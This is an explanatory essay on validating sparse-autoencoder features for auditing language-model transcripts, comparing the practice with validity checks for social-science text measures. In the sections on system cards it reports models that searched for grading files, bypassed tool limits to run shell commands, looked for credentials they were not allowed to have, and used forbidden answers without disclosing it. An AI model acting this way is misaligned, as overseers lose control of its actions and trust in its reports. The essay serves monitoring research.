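# Validating unsupervised text features used to audit language model behaviour at scale

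## How are transcripts turned into unsupervised feature labels?

Auditors study how a language model behaves mostly through text. The basic unit is the transcript, which is the written record of one session with a model, including its messages and, where available, its reasoning and its tool calls (the commands it uses to run code, search files or contact other systems). Several research groups now tag large collections of transcripts automatically with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool from interpretability research. An SAE takes the internal numbers that a language model produces while processing a text and rewrites them in terms of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Each feature has a short label, such as "strategic manipulation" or "asks a clarifying question". Auditors can then count how often each label appears, compare the counts between two models or two stages of training,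 and read the transcripts where something unusual turns up.

Labelling is automated because there is too much text for people to read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a model as it learned to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Two training runs produced 6,400 transcripts of about 50,000 tokens each, or 320 million tokens in total (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 16,000 hours, or eight working years, to read them once. Reading a sample helps much less with rare behaviour than with common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript out of 2,000, a random sample of 200 will miss it about nine times out of ten.

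An auditor can also use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a text and decides whether it has a stated property. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, object that judges get expensive at scale and that their verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt. When they compared the outputs of many models, their SAE method used 3.5 million tokens of model processing, against more than 25 million for two methods built on language models alone, largely because the same tags can be reused in every later comparison. A more basic limitation is that someone has to tell the judge what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their whole case for SAEs on this. They accept that simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting a concept named in advance, but argue that SAEs are useful for listing concepts nobody thought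 to ask about.

A supervised classifier for deception learns from examples that people have marked as deceptive or honest. An unsupervised method finds regularities in the data without marked examples or a list of categories, and a person or, now usually, another language model names them afterwards. Each label is therefore a guess about a category the method has already found, and it can be wrong even when the category is real. Social scientists have long worked this way with topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of themes learned from word patterns.

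### From text to features

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers encoding what the model has computed about that token in its context. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same one may be high on seemingly unrelated inputs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the remedy. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this method assumes a network represents concepts as directions in the space of activations. It also assumes that the network fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by keeping them almost at right angles. If so, it should be possible to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

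The SAE learns that dictionary. Call the activation vector on one token x. The SAE encodes it and then tries to rebuild it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than x. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec are what training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that turns every negative number into zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a fixed offset plus the directions of the active features, each scaled by how active it is. Training minimises, on average over a great many tokens,

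L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for fewer active features. Templeton and colleagues weight each activation by the length of its column in W_dec, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this to represent vectors of 4,096 numbers with a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 128 on average could be active at once.

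L contains no term for meaning or misbehaviour. The features often match concepts a person would recognise, but this is an empirical finding and it holds unevenly. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as a third of what the model computed at that layer may have no corresponding feature. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

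By this point the analyst has made two choices that can introduce error, the layer and the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. In the system card (the safety report published with a release) for its later model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Many analysts use an existing dictionary. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Its categories therefore come from those conversations rather than from the texts under study, and it will miss any behaviour that was too rare or too new to get a feature in training. Only 61,521 of the dictionary's 65,536 features had labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing because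 Goodfire removed a large share of the harmful features, which are the ones an audit for misbehaviour most needs.

### Whose activations?

The reader model is the model whose activations the SAE decomposes, and the audited model is the one whose behaviour the transcripts record. The two can be different. Jiang and colleagues used Llama to process text from Grok-4, GPT-5 and a range of other models. In the Diplomacy study, the player was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the reader was Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B. This is convenient because an auditor needs only the text, and so can study models whose developers keep their internals secret.

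The features describe the text of the transcript, which a separate reader model processes as a finished document. If a "deception" feature fires on a passage, the auditor learns how the reader model, such as Gemma or Llama, represents that passage, but learns nothing directly about what the audited model was computing when it wrote it. If a lie looks like an honest statement in context, the reader model will represent it as one.

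Anthropic's procedure is different because the company trained its SAE on a snapshot of Mythos Preview itself, so the activations can carry information that the text lacks. In one case, Anthropic reports, features for evasion and secrecy fired while the model planned how to get around a blocked permission, though the text made no reference to concealment. This is an advantage, but a feature can also fire when the model isn't engaging in the behaviour it represents. Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature fired because the model was reading about a concept or writing a fictional character who invoked it.

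### From tokens to a yes or no

An SAE gives a list of activations for every token, but an auditor usually wants one value per transcript. Turning the activations into that value is called aggregation, and some decisions come before it. Yan and colleagues counted only tokens the audited model produced, leaving out the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), game updates and tool responses. Otherwise, a threat from an opposing player would count towards the audited model's aggression. They also cut each transcript into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens, so the reader model never processes a promise together with its betrayal 30,000 tokens later.

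Jiang and colleagues score each feature i by its highest activation on any token t in the transcript, v_i = max_t a_i,t. The maximum suits behaviour that matters even if it happens once, but it gives long transcripts more chances to score high. The mean averages a single incident away over thousands of ordinary tokens, and the sum grows with both how often the feature fires and how long the transcript is. Yan and colleagues computed all three, plus whether the feature fired at all, and correlated each with the stage of training. The sum did best in their later checks, but they kept the others because different aggregation methods found different kinds of features.

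Another option is to average the token representations first and then encode the average. Because σ is non-linear, this gives a different result from encoding each token and averaging the features. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries both ways and drew 1,000 features at random from each. By their test, 34.8% of the features from averaged text represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% of those from single tokens.

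The next step is to choose a threshold above which a transcript counts as having the feature. The most permissive threshold is zero. Jiang and colleagues come close to this, though they state their rule in two ways, once as more than one active token and once as at least one. Low thresholds let in weak activations, which are less specific. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and tourist attractions. Anthropic used a much higher threshold, flagging a transcript only if its maximum activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection of transcripts. This is sensible for deciding what to read first, but it can't show how common a behaviour is, because about 1% of the calibration set will be flagged whether the behaviour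 is rampant there or absent.

### Writing the label

So far, a feature is only a number in a list. To name it, Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten texts on which the feature fired, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it did not. They ask the model for the most specific and concise property that the first group has and the second lacks, and tell it to consider the words before the marked tokens as well. The model returns a short label and a one-sentence description. Most features keep the labels they came with, which were written from examples in the original chat data. For the features that matter most to a comparison, Jiang and colleagues write new labels from the texts under study.

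Twenty texts are little evidence on which to base a label. The prompt also asks for a single unified property where possible, so a feature that responds to two unrelated things will tend to get a label that covers only one of them or blurs both. Yan and colleagues have their labelling model rate each feature from 1 to 5 for interest, then drop those below 3 and group the rest into broader themes. For many of its features, Anthropic instead began with a list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted), and searched the dictionary for features that separated matched pairs of texts with and without each concept. The dictionary was still unsupervised, but the concepts chosen in advance guided which features Anthropic examined. Researchers can score labels by testing whether they predict where a feature fires.

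### A small example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a coding assistant has changed between versions, and has three very short transcripts. Everything here is invented, and each word counts as one token. From the new version:

- Transcript A: "Which of the two tests should I fix first?"
- Transcript B: "I'll skip the failing test so that the check passes."

From the old version:

- Transcript C: "Sorry, I missed a sneaky bug. The test passes now."

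The dictionary has four features, as yet unnamed. In transcript B, feature 2 has an activation of 2.1 on "skip", 0.4 on "failing", 1.0 on "test", 1.8 on "check" and 3.0 on "passes", and zero on the other five words. The maximum is 3.0. Doing the same for every feature and transcript gives this:

| | A (new) | B (new) | C (old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
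| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Feature 4 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The 0.6 in transcript C comes from the word "sneaky". The auditor sets the threshold at 1.0, has a language model write labels from these and other texts, and works out how often each label appears in each version:

| Label | A (new) | B (new) | C (old) | New version | Old version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user a question | yes | no | no | 50% | 0% | +50 |
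| Works around a check | no | yes | no | 50% | 0% | +50 |
| Apologises | no | no | yes | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Mentions software tests | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The table suggests that the new version has started to work around checks. If the threshold were lowered to anything above zero, one adjective would be enough to give transcript C a yes for feature 2. The old version's rate would then go from 0% to 100%, the difference would change from +50 to −50 percentage points, and the auditor would report the opposite trend.

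The other choices can cause similar errors. With the mean instead of the maximum, feature 2 scores 0.83 in transcript B, below the threshold of 1.0, so the workaround is missed. A smaller dictionary, or one from another layer, might have had a single feature covering both tests and ways around them, which would have flagged all three transcripts. The label "works around a check" is also more specific than the example supports, since "talks about skipping something" fits transcript B just as well. Distinguishing between the two labels would require more texts, including some that mention skipping something but contain no workaround and some that contain a workaround but don't mention skipping.

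Real comparisons use the same arithmetic on thousands of texts. Jiang and colleagues subtract one collection's feature frequencies from the other's and take the 200 features with the largest gaps, ignoring gaps below three percentage points. They relabel these features, then have a language model condense the list into at most ten hypotheses. With some 60,000 features to choose from, a few will be selected by chance or because of a poor label, so an LLM judge then checks each hypothesis against every response in both collections.

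## What have auditors claimed on the strength of these features?

Suppose a feature labelled "works around a check" fires in more of a coding assistant's transcripts after an update. An auditor could make any of three claims from this. A discovery claim is that the update may have changed how the assistant deals with checks, and that someone should investigate. A flagging claim is that the transcripts where the feature fires are worth reading first. A measurement claim is that the assistant now works around checks in, say, 12% of sessions, up from 5%.

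These claims need different amounts of support. Discovery can still be useful when many labels are wrong, since a false lead only takes time to check. Flagging works if reviewers find enough problems in the transcripts they read to justify reading them, though they learn nothing about the transcripts nobody opened. In a measurement, every false flag and every miss affects the result, and if errors are more common in one version than the other, they can produce a trend by themselves. Most published uses of SAE features are discovery or flagging, even when they include a percentage.

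### Differences between models

Jiang and colleagues make the widest range of discovery claims. Before comparing models, they tested their Llama dictionary on texts with known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers in different tones, such as casual or sarcastic. For each genre or tone, they took the five features with the largest gap in frequency and had GPT-5 score how closely the labels matched the true difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

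That is respectable, but a plain language model did about as well. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the two collections and asked for the main difference in a sentence, it scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The scoring is also rough. For the "organized" tone, the top feature's label, "Q/A transition points in educational content", got half marks. But the model had been instructed to produce this tone by laying out its answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label arguably describes the text better than "organized" does.

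The SAE had a larger advantage when nobody knew the answer in advance. Jiang and colleagues separately compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other recent models, using their answers to 1,000 chat prompts. For each feature, they counted only the model's lead over whichever of the nine showed it most often. Their best-known finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the others. One example is a riddle about eggs going in and out of a carton, where the final question is how many have left "the basket". Grok-4 points out that the riddle never mentioned a basket, answers it under several readings, and asks for more context in case none is right.

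The 20 points are the count of the LLM judge (mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash) that checked the hypotheses. So the SAE made the discovery and the judge made the measurement, and the measurement depends heavily on the wording of the hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues report several versions of roughly this property, including some from two methods that used language models without an SAE:

| Property the judge looked for | Source of the hypothesis | Grok-4's lead (points) |
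|---|---|---|
| Clarifies ambiguities | SAE | 20 |
| Asks for more context or details to clarify what the user wants | SAE | 45.6 |
| Anticipates needs or ambiguities, or offers to refine the answer | LLM, summarising differences | 17.7 |
| Playful and user-centred, acknowledges ambiguities, offers to re-evaluate | LLM, clustering differences | 17.8 |

These aren't quite the same property. A closing line like "let me know if you meant something else" fits the second description but perhaps not the first. An auditor reporting how much more often Grok-4 seeks clarification could choose figures from 18 to 46, all from the same responses. It seems safe to say that Grok-4 does this more than its rivals, but how much more depends on the definition used, which the SAE can't settle.

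SAE features also showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with phrases like "Of course!" 51 points more often than any other model. The largest gaps that the two LLM-only methods found for the same model were 13 and 8 points. GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained corrupted characters 35 points more often than the next model's, a difference an auditor would be unlikely to ask a judge about. The corruption may come from the software that handled the text, so this finding is best treated as a lead. Across these comparisons of many models, the SAE's hypotheses had larger gaps on average and held up more often than those of the LLM-only methods. When there were only two collections to compare, they held up about as often.

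The cost saving also shrank to about twofold with only two collections. The cost figures cover only proposing hypotheses. Whichever method proposes them, the judge still has to read every response before anyone can calculate a percentage.

Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a gap of more than one percentage point. That threshold is low for collections of a thousand responses. If the true rate of some property were 10% in both collections, and the samples were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of more than a point in the predicted direction nearly a quarter of the time. The judge also checks each hypothesis on the same responses that suggested it, which protects against a bad label but not against a difference that arose by chance in those responses. These problems don't cast doubt on gaps of 20 or 50 points, but they make the smallest ones hard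 to rely on, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.2-point lead in sarcastic or disingenuous agreement.

Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system prompt announcing that it was being evaluated. With the announcement, the share of responses in which the judge found detailed step-by-step analysis rose by 22 percentage points. A prompt announcing that the model was deployed in production raised a very similar property by 18 points. The model may therefore explain itself more after any notice of this kind, not only when told it is being evaluated.

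### Correlations planted on purpose

The same tags can show which properties of a text tend to occur together. An auditor might want to know, for example, whether offensive language in a dataset clusters around one group of people. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

Here P(i) is the share of texts in which feature i fires, and P(i, j) is the share in which both features fire. NPMI is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never do. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the analysis keeps only pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

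A test with a known answer mixed ten artificial texts into 990 from the Pile, a large public text collection. In one version the ten were Croatian texts full of emojis, in another they were slang discussions of baseball rules, and in a third they were conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. Ten texts in a thousand are enough for normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), the measure used here. If a "Croatian" feature fires only on the ten, and an "emoji" feature fires on the ten and on ten others, their NPMI is still 0.85.

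The SAE method recovered all the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations was inconsistent, and changing the order of the texts could make it miss one. In a larger test, the language model read 10,000 texts in ten batches. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the slang about baseball in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. When 0.2% were planted, it detected a planted correlation in one of 40 attempts.

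This is good evidence that the correlations show up in the features, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find them. Jiang and colleagues knew which correlations they had planted, and identified the relevant pairs by searching the labels for words like "Croatian" and "emoji". With 61,521 labelled features there are nearly 1.9 billion possible pairs, and they acknowledge that someone has to go through the candidates by hand. The dictionary also has to contain the right features. When they repeated the test with a 16,000-feature dictionary for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, they recovered none of the correlations, probably because the dictionary often lacked the features needed. For example, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

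On real data, the method found associations that make sense. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, features for questions and answers occurred with features for software because of posts from the Stack Exchange forums. When a judge checked the pairs independently, the method's pairs were more strongly correlated than those from a language model or from a correlated topic model (one that allows themes to occur together). Jiang and colleagues later used the method to trace an odd stock phrase to the training data of the open model Tulu-3.

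### Trends across generations

Many auditors want to claim that some behaviour has been rising, and a comparison over time by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to making that claim. They collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and kept only the features whose frequency rose from each model to the next. They ranked these features by the gap between the oldest and newest model, relabelled the top 50, and had the judge check the resulting hypotheses. Newer models gave more explanations that acknowledge trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they also began to offer personalised follow-ups.

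Five numbers in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of rising from first to last, so about 500 of some 61,500 features would rise in every generation even if none had a real trend. Ranking by the size of the gap removes most of these, since an accidental rise is usually small, and the judge's figures are a further check. Still, a rise in every generation is weaker evidence than it sounds when it was found by searching tens of thousands of features.

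Their study of role-play has a better design. They looked for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together more strongly with each model generation. About 70 pairs passed their filters, and they picked one largely because it interested them. It linked role-play prompts with a response feature originally labelled as poetic descriptions of natural phenomena. After a fresh look at the examples, the label was changed to settings and objects described as if they were alive. Jiang and colleagues then generated 185 new role-play prompts, collected new answers from all five models and had the judge count how many used personification. Personification became more common over the generations, and GPT-5 used it in almost every answer.

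The new prompts make this a real test, because a chance pattern in the first sample would probably not have reappeared. But the test covered only one pair in 70, so nobody knows how many of the others would have passed. The evidence for the trend is again the judge's count, while the SAE led to a question that few people would have thought to ask. Yan and colleagues come closer to using the features themselves as measurements in their Diplomacy study, where they correlate activations with the stage of training.

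### Differences and causes

All of these comparisons pick out the features that differ most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a similar method that OpenAI's researchers had used earlier to look for the cause of a behaviour. The method compares a model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) and selects the features whose activity changed most. It then steers with each one, adding its direction to the model's activations or subtracting it, to see how the output changes. However, the features that changed most do not necessarily produce the behaviour.

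Their alternative uses a single model and compares good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each feature, it estimates how much its activity on the prompt favoured the bad answer over the good one. They used 35 pairs of answers to test this on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and become more broadly misaligned. The top 100 features by this estimate included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 features whose activity had changed most. They found the same in a second model, which validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

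An auditor can skip this step when only describing a change in behaviour, but needs it to claim that something inside the model caused the change. The step requires access to the audited model's own activations.

### Flagging transcripts during training

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has the clearest case of flagging. The company monitored transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. Its initial list of concepts covered deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Analysts then added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

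Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature reached its 99th-percentile threshold. A pipeline built on Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts. Anthropic removed the clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and reviewed the worst by hand. These later steps have to remove many ordinary transcripts, because each feature flags 1% of them. If 50 features fired independently (an invented number, as Anthropic doesn't say how many it used), about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag.

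The card presents three episodes from this process:

- The model searched the file system for anything related to the scoring of its task while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. It eventually found files with the grading criteria.
- The model had a task to do in a web browser and decided that its tools weren't enough. It opened the computer's application finder and used that to run shell commands directly. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired as it planned and did this.
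- The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered the idea.

In the first two episodes, the feature only had to lead a reviewer to the transcript. The search and shell commands can be read there, and they would be just as worrying if the feature's label were wrong. The concern about the emptied files does depend on the label. Emptying them looks like a reasonable response to a missing tool, and Anthropic says that it produced a valid solution. The episode is troubling because of how Anthropic interprets the feature. On its interpretation, the model represented its own action as morally wrong, so rewarding that action might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

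Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful, and they do support that claim. But it doesn't report the pipeline's rates of false flags or misses, how many transcripts it sampled, or how many flags it discarded as uninteresting. Readers therefore can't tell what share of the transcripts reviewers opened contained a serious case, or how much similar behaviour went unflagged.

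Misses matter most when an auditor draws conclusions from a feature being inactive, as Anthropic does in discussing another episode. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without saying so. Features related to cheating fired strongly once the answer had appeared, but no concerning feature was active while the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. That may well be right, but the inference depends on how reliably the features would detect a deliberate search, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

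A stronger activation doesn't always mean more misbehaviour, either. In another experiment, Anthropic took a transcript in which the model had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model then searched less, often because it refused to continue. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the act and the idea that it is bad. If so, a rise in the feature's average activation could accompany either more misconduct or more caution about it.

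### How Anthropic's practice has changed

SAE features were a fairly new tool for this purpose. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 described experimenting with them, among other interpretability methods, as practical aids for investigating behaviour. The Mythos Preview card was the first to use feature monitoring at such a scale, and by the summer the company had largely stopped using it.

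In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported using trained probes for the first pass. A probe detects one concept chosen in advance, using a direction in the activations that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. For most of the later training, Anthropic ran its probes on every transcript rather than on samples as before. The clustering, filtering and manual review stayed much the same. To examine flagged transcripts more closely, Anthropic mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short text descriptions. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain hallucinations.

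A probe's flag can be useful even if its label is inaccurate. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had found the reference solution to its coding task in the project's history, used it and never mentioned it in its report. The flag led a reviewer to a transcript worth reading, but a count of "bored" transcripts would have been useless as a measure of boredom and little better as a measure of cheating.

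The June card also reports that Anthropic tried and failed to use SAE features to measure grader awareness, the model's internal recognition that something will score its work. The natural language autoencoder found a good deal of it in some coding environments, and simple probes gave broadly similar results. Anthropic suggests that its SAE dictionaries may lack the relevant features, or that its way of interpreting features may have failed to identify them. An auditor who relied on SAE features alone could have concluded that there was no grader awareness.

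Anthropic also claimed that grader awareness had increased during training, based on two measures from the natural language autoencoder and a separate monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. All three measures rose in the environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. But the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder, so the evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

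By July, the corresponding analysis no longer used SAE features. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used internal evidence to explain transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator examined them with the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic lists the recurring themes, such as actions that the model represented as destructive while carrying them out, and gives examples of several, but doesn't say how common any of them is.

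## What must a text measure show before social scientists trust it?

Political scientists were using unsupervised text categories as measures more than a decade before auditors took up SAEs. In *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010) fitted a topic model to more than 118,000 US Senate speeches and used it to track what senators paid attention to between 1997 and 2004. To conclude from such a model that the Senate was spending more time on defence, researchers first had to show that the topic named "defence" rose and fell with talk about defence.

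### Why unsupervised measures need more checking

*Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013), which became a standard guide to the problem, sets out four principles. The first is that all quantitative models of language are wrong, but some are useful. A topic model, for example, typically ignores word order, which speechwriters do not, so a model has to be judged by how well it does a particular job. The second is that automated methods extend careful reading but don't replace it. The third is that no method is best for every task, so a method's success with press releases is weak evidence that it will work on court rulings. The fourth is to "validate, validate, validate".

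Validation is fairly simple for a supervised method. Suppose a researcher wants to find speeches that attack the other party. Trained coders label 1,000 speeches according to written rules, a classifier learns from 800 of them, and the researcher scores it against the coders' labels on the remaining 200. This gives an error rate for a category that the researcher defined in advance. The error rate can still mislead, for example if the rules were poor or later speeches use different language.

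A topic model comes with no such answers. It learns the topics and assigns them to documents at the same time, as Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) note in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*. The researcher must then decide whether a topic is coherent, name it, and check whether it measures the named concept well. A good statistical fit doesn't answer these questions, because the model's assumptions are chosen for convenience, not to describe how politics works. Grimmer and Stewart recommend combining statistical, experimental and substantive evidence until the measure is as credible as a supervised one would have been. An analyst can also have people code new texts for the named concept and compare the topic with their labels, as with a supervised measure.

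Ying and colleagues add that most topic models are used once. Political scientists tested NOMINATE, a measure of legislators' ideology based on their votes, at length before thousands of studies used it. With a topic model, researchers usually fit the model, validate it and report the findings in the same article. SAE dictionaries fall between these two cases. Many auditors can share one dictionary, so they could share some of the validation, but each new collection of transcripts and each new threshold can change what a feature measures.

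### The kinds of evidence

The easiest check is for face validity, which a measure has if its output looks right to informed readers. For example, a specialist on Congress might read the 20 press releases that score highest on a "farm subsidies" topic and agree that they are about farm subsidies.

A measure is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. For a topic model, this could mean fitting the model to the same speeches again from a different random starting point. A measure that changes every time can't be tracking much, but even a perfectly consistent one may measure the wrong thing. The textbook chapter *Measurement quality* gives the example of someone who believes that the length of people's index fingers reflects their self-esteem. Measuring fingers with a ruler would give very consistent results, but they wouldn't show how much self-esteem anyone has.

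Quinn and colleagues sorted the remaining evidence into five kinds, and later reviews draw on their scheme. The first is semantic validity, the extent to which the texts in a category share a coherent meaning and the categories relate to each other sensibly. Barnes and Hicks, for example, labelled one topic the European debt crisis, and its most prominent word stems include "eurozone", "crisi" and "greec", which fit the label. But Ying and colleagues note that the list also includes "year" and "last", which could belong to almost any topic, and "auster" and "deficit", which seem to fit two other topics in the same article better. They treat word lists like this as evidence of content validity, meaning that a measure covers what belongs to the concept and leaves out what doesn't.

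Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. Blumenau and Lauderdale coded 200 documents by hand for whether they concerned the euro crisis. This gave them a separate judgement that the topic model's topics should agree with.

A measure also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it differs from measures of other concepts. Ying and colleagues give an example from senators' Facebook posts, where one topic's top words were "health", "care", "access", "affordable", "services", "coverage", "healthcare", "medicaid", "mental" and "medicare". A reader could label this topic "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". If female legislators use it more than male ones, the two labels lead to very different conclusions about what women do in office. One way to choose between them is to score posts about abortion that never mention insurance, and posts about insurance that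 never mention abortion.

A text measure has predictive validity when it corresponds to events or outcomes outside the text. For instance, a topic about the use of military force should surge when the country goes to war. The name is slightly misleading, since the event can come before the text or at the same time. These checks tend to cover only a few topics. Motolinia, for example, fitted a 450-topic model and reported comparisons with outside events for two topics.

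Hypothesis validity means that a measure gives sensible results when researchers use it to test a theory. Grimmer found in 2010 that senators write more in their press releases about issues handled by the committees they chair. No one doubted this beforehand, so it was a good test of the topics.

### The theory behind the list

Most of these terms came from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl considered qualities such as anxiety, for which no single outcome settles who has the quality. They argued that such a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of relations that a theory proposes between the construct, other constructs and observable events. A researcher validates a test by checking whether its scores fit those relations.

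If a measure doesn't behave as a hypothesis predicts, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The most useful hypotheses for validation are therefore those that readers already accept. If Grimmer's topics had shown committee chairs ignoring their own committees' business, readers would have doubted the topics rather than their understanding of the Senate. Auditors have far fewer established facts about when language models deceive people. They can partly make up for this by planting a behaviour and checking whether the features detect it, as Jiang and colleagues did with artificial correlations.

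Campbell and Fiske, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), worried that measures may agree because they share a method rather than because they measure the same trait. Two questionnaires, for example, may give similar results only because some people tick "agree" to everything. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods. Scores for one trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from one method. They also put reliability and validity on a single scale, defining reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones.

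Messick argued in 1995 that all these kinds of evidence serve a single judgement about whether the evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. An analyst therefore can't rely only on whichever kind of validity a measure happens to have. Messick named two general ways a measure can fail. It can cover too little of the construct, as a "deception" feature would if it responded to false statements but not to misleading omissions, or it can respond to something irrelevant, such as transcript length.

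Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word like "democracy". From this, a researcher chooses one explicit definition, the systematised concept. Indicators are the procedures that put the definition into practice, and applying them to cases produces scores. On this account, a measurement is valid if its scores reflect the chosen definition, and better measurement won't settle a dispute over the definition itself. Similarly, *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) attributes arguments over formulas for measuring an algorithm's fairness to different theories of what fairness is.

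Work with SAE features often reverses this order. Researchers start with the scores, then choose a label that refers to a background concept like "deception" or "manipulation", and may never write an explicit definition. Two auditors might then read the same flagged transcript, in which an assistant leaves a failed test out of its summary, and disagree about whether the flag is an error.

### Where the traditions disagree

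Many psychologists have denied that face validity is evidence. Anne Anastasi wrote in *Psychological Testing* that it isn't validity in the technical sense, because it concerns what a test appears to measure. Researchers who work with text give it more weight. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) lists face validity as one of six aspects of construct validity. Ying and colleagues call careful qualitative evaluation "arguably the most important validation", but exclude authors' own readings from their review of published evidence because other people can't check them.

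Inspecting a measure's output is a better way to reject the measure than to confirm it. If the highest-scoring texts have nothing to do with the label, the label is wrong. But a good fit among those texts doesn't show whether the label also describes weaker activations, or which texts the feature missed. Readers who already know the label are also likely to judge the fit generously. Desai and colleagues count it as face validity when people verify a sample of 100 measurements made by a language model. If the same people had coded the texts without seeing the model's answers, the exercise would have been a convergent test and harder to pass.

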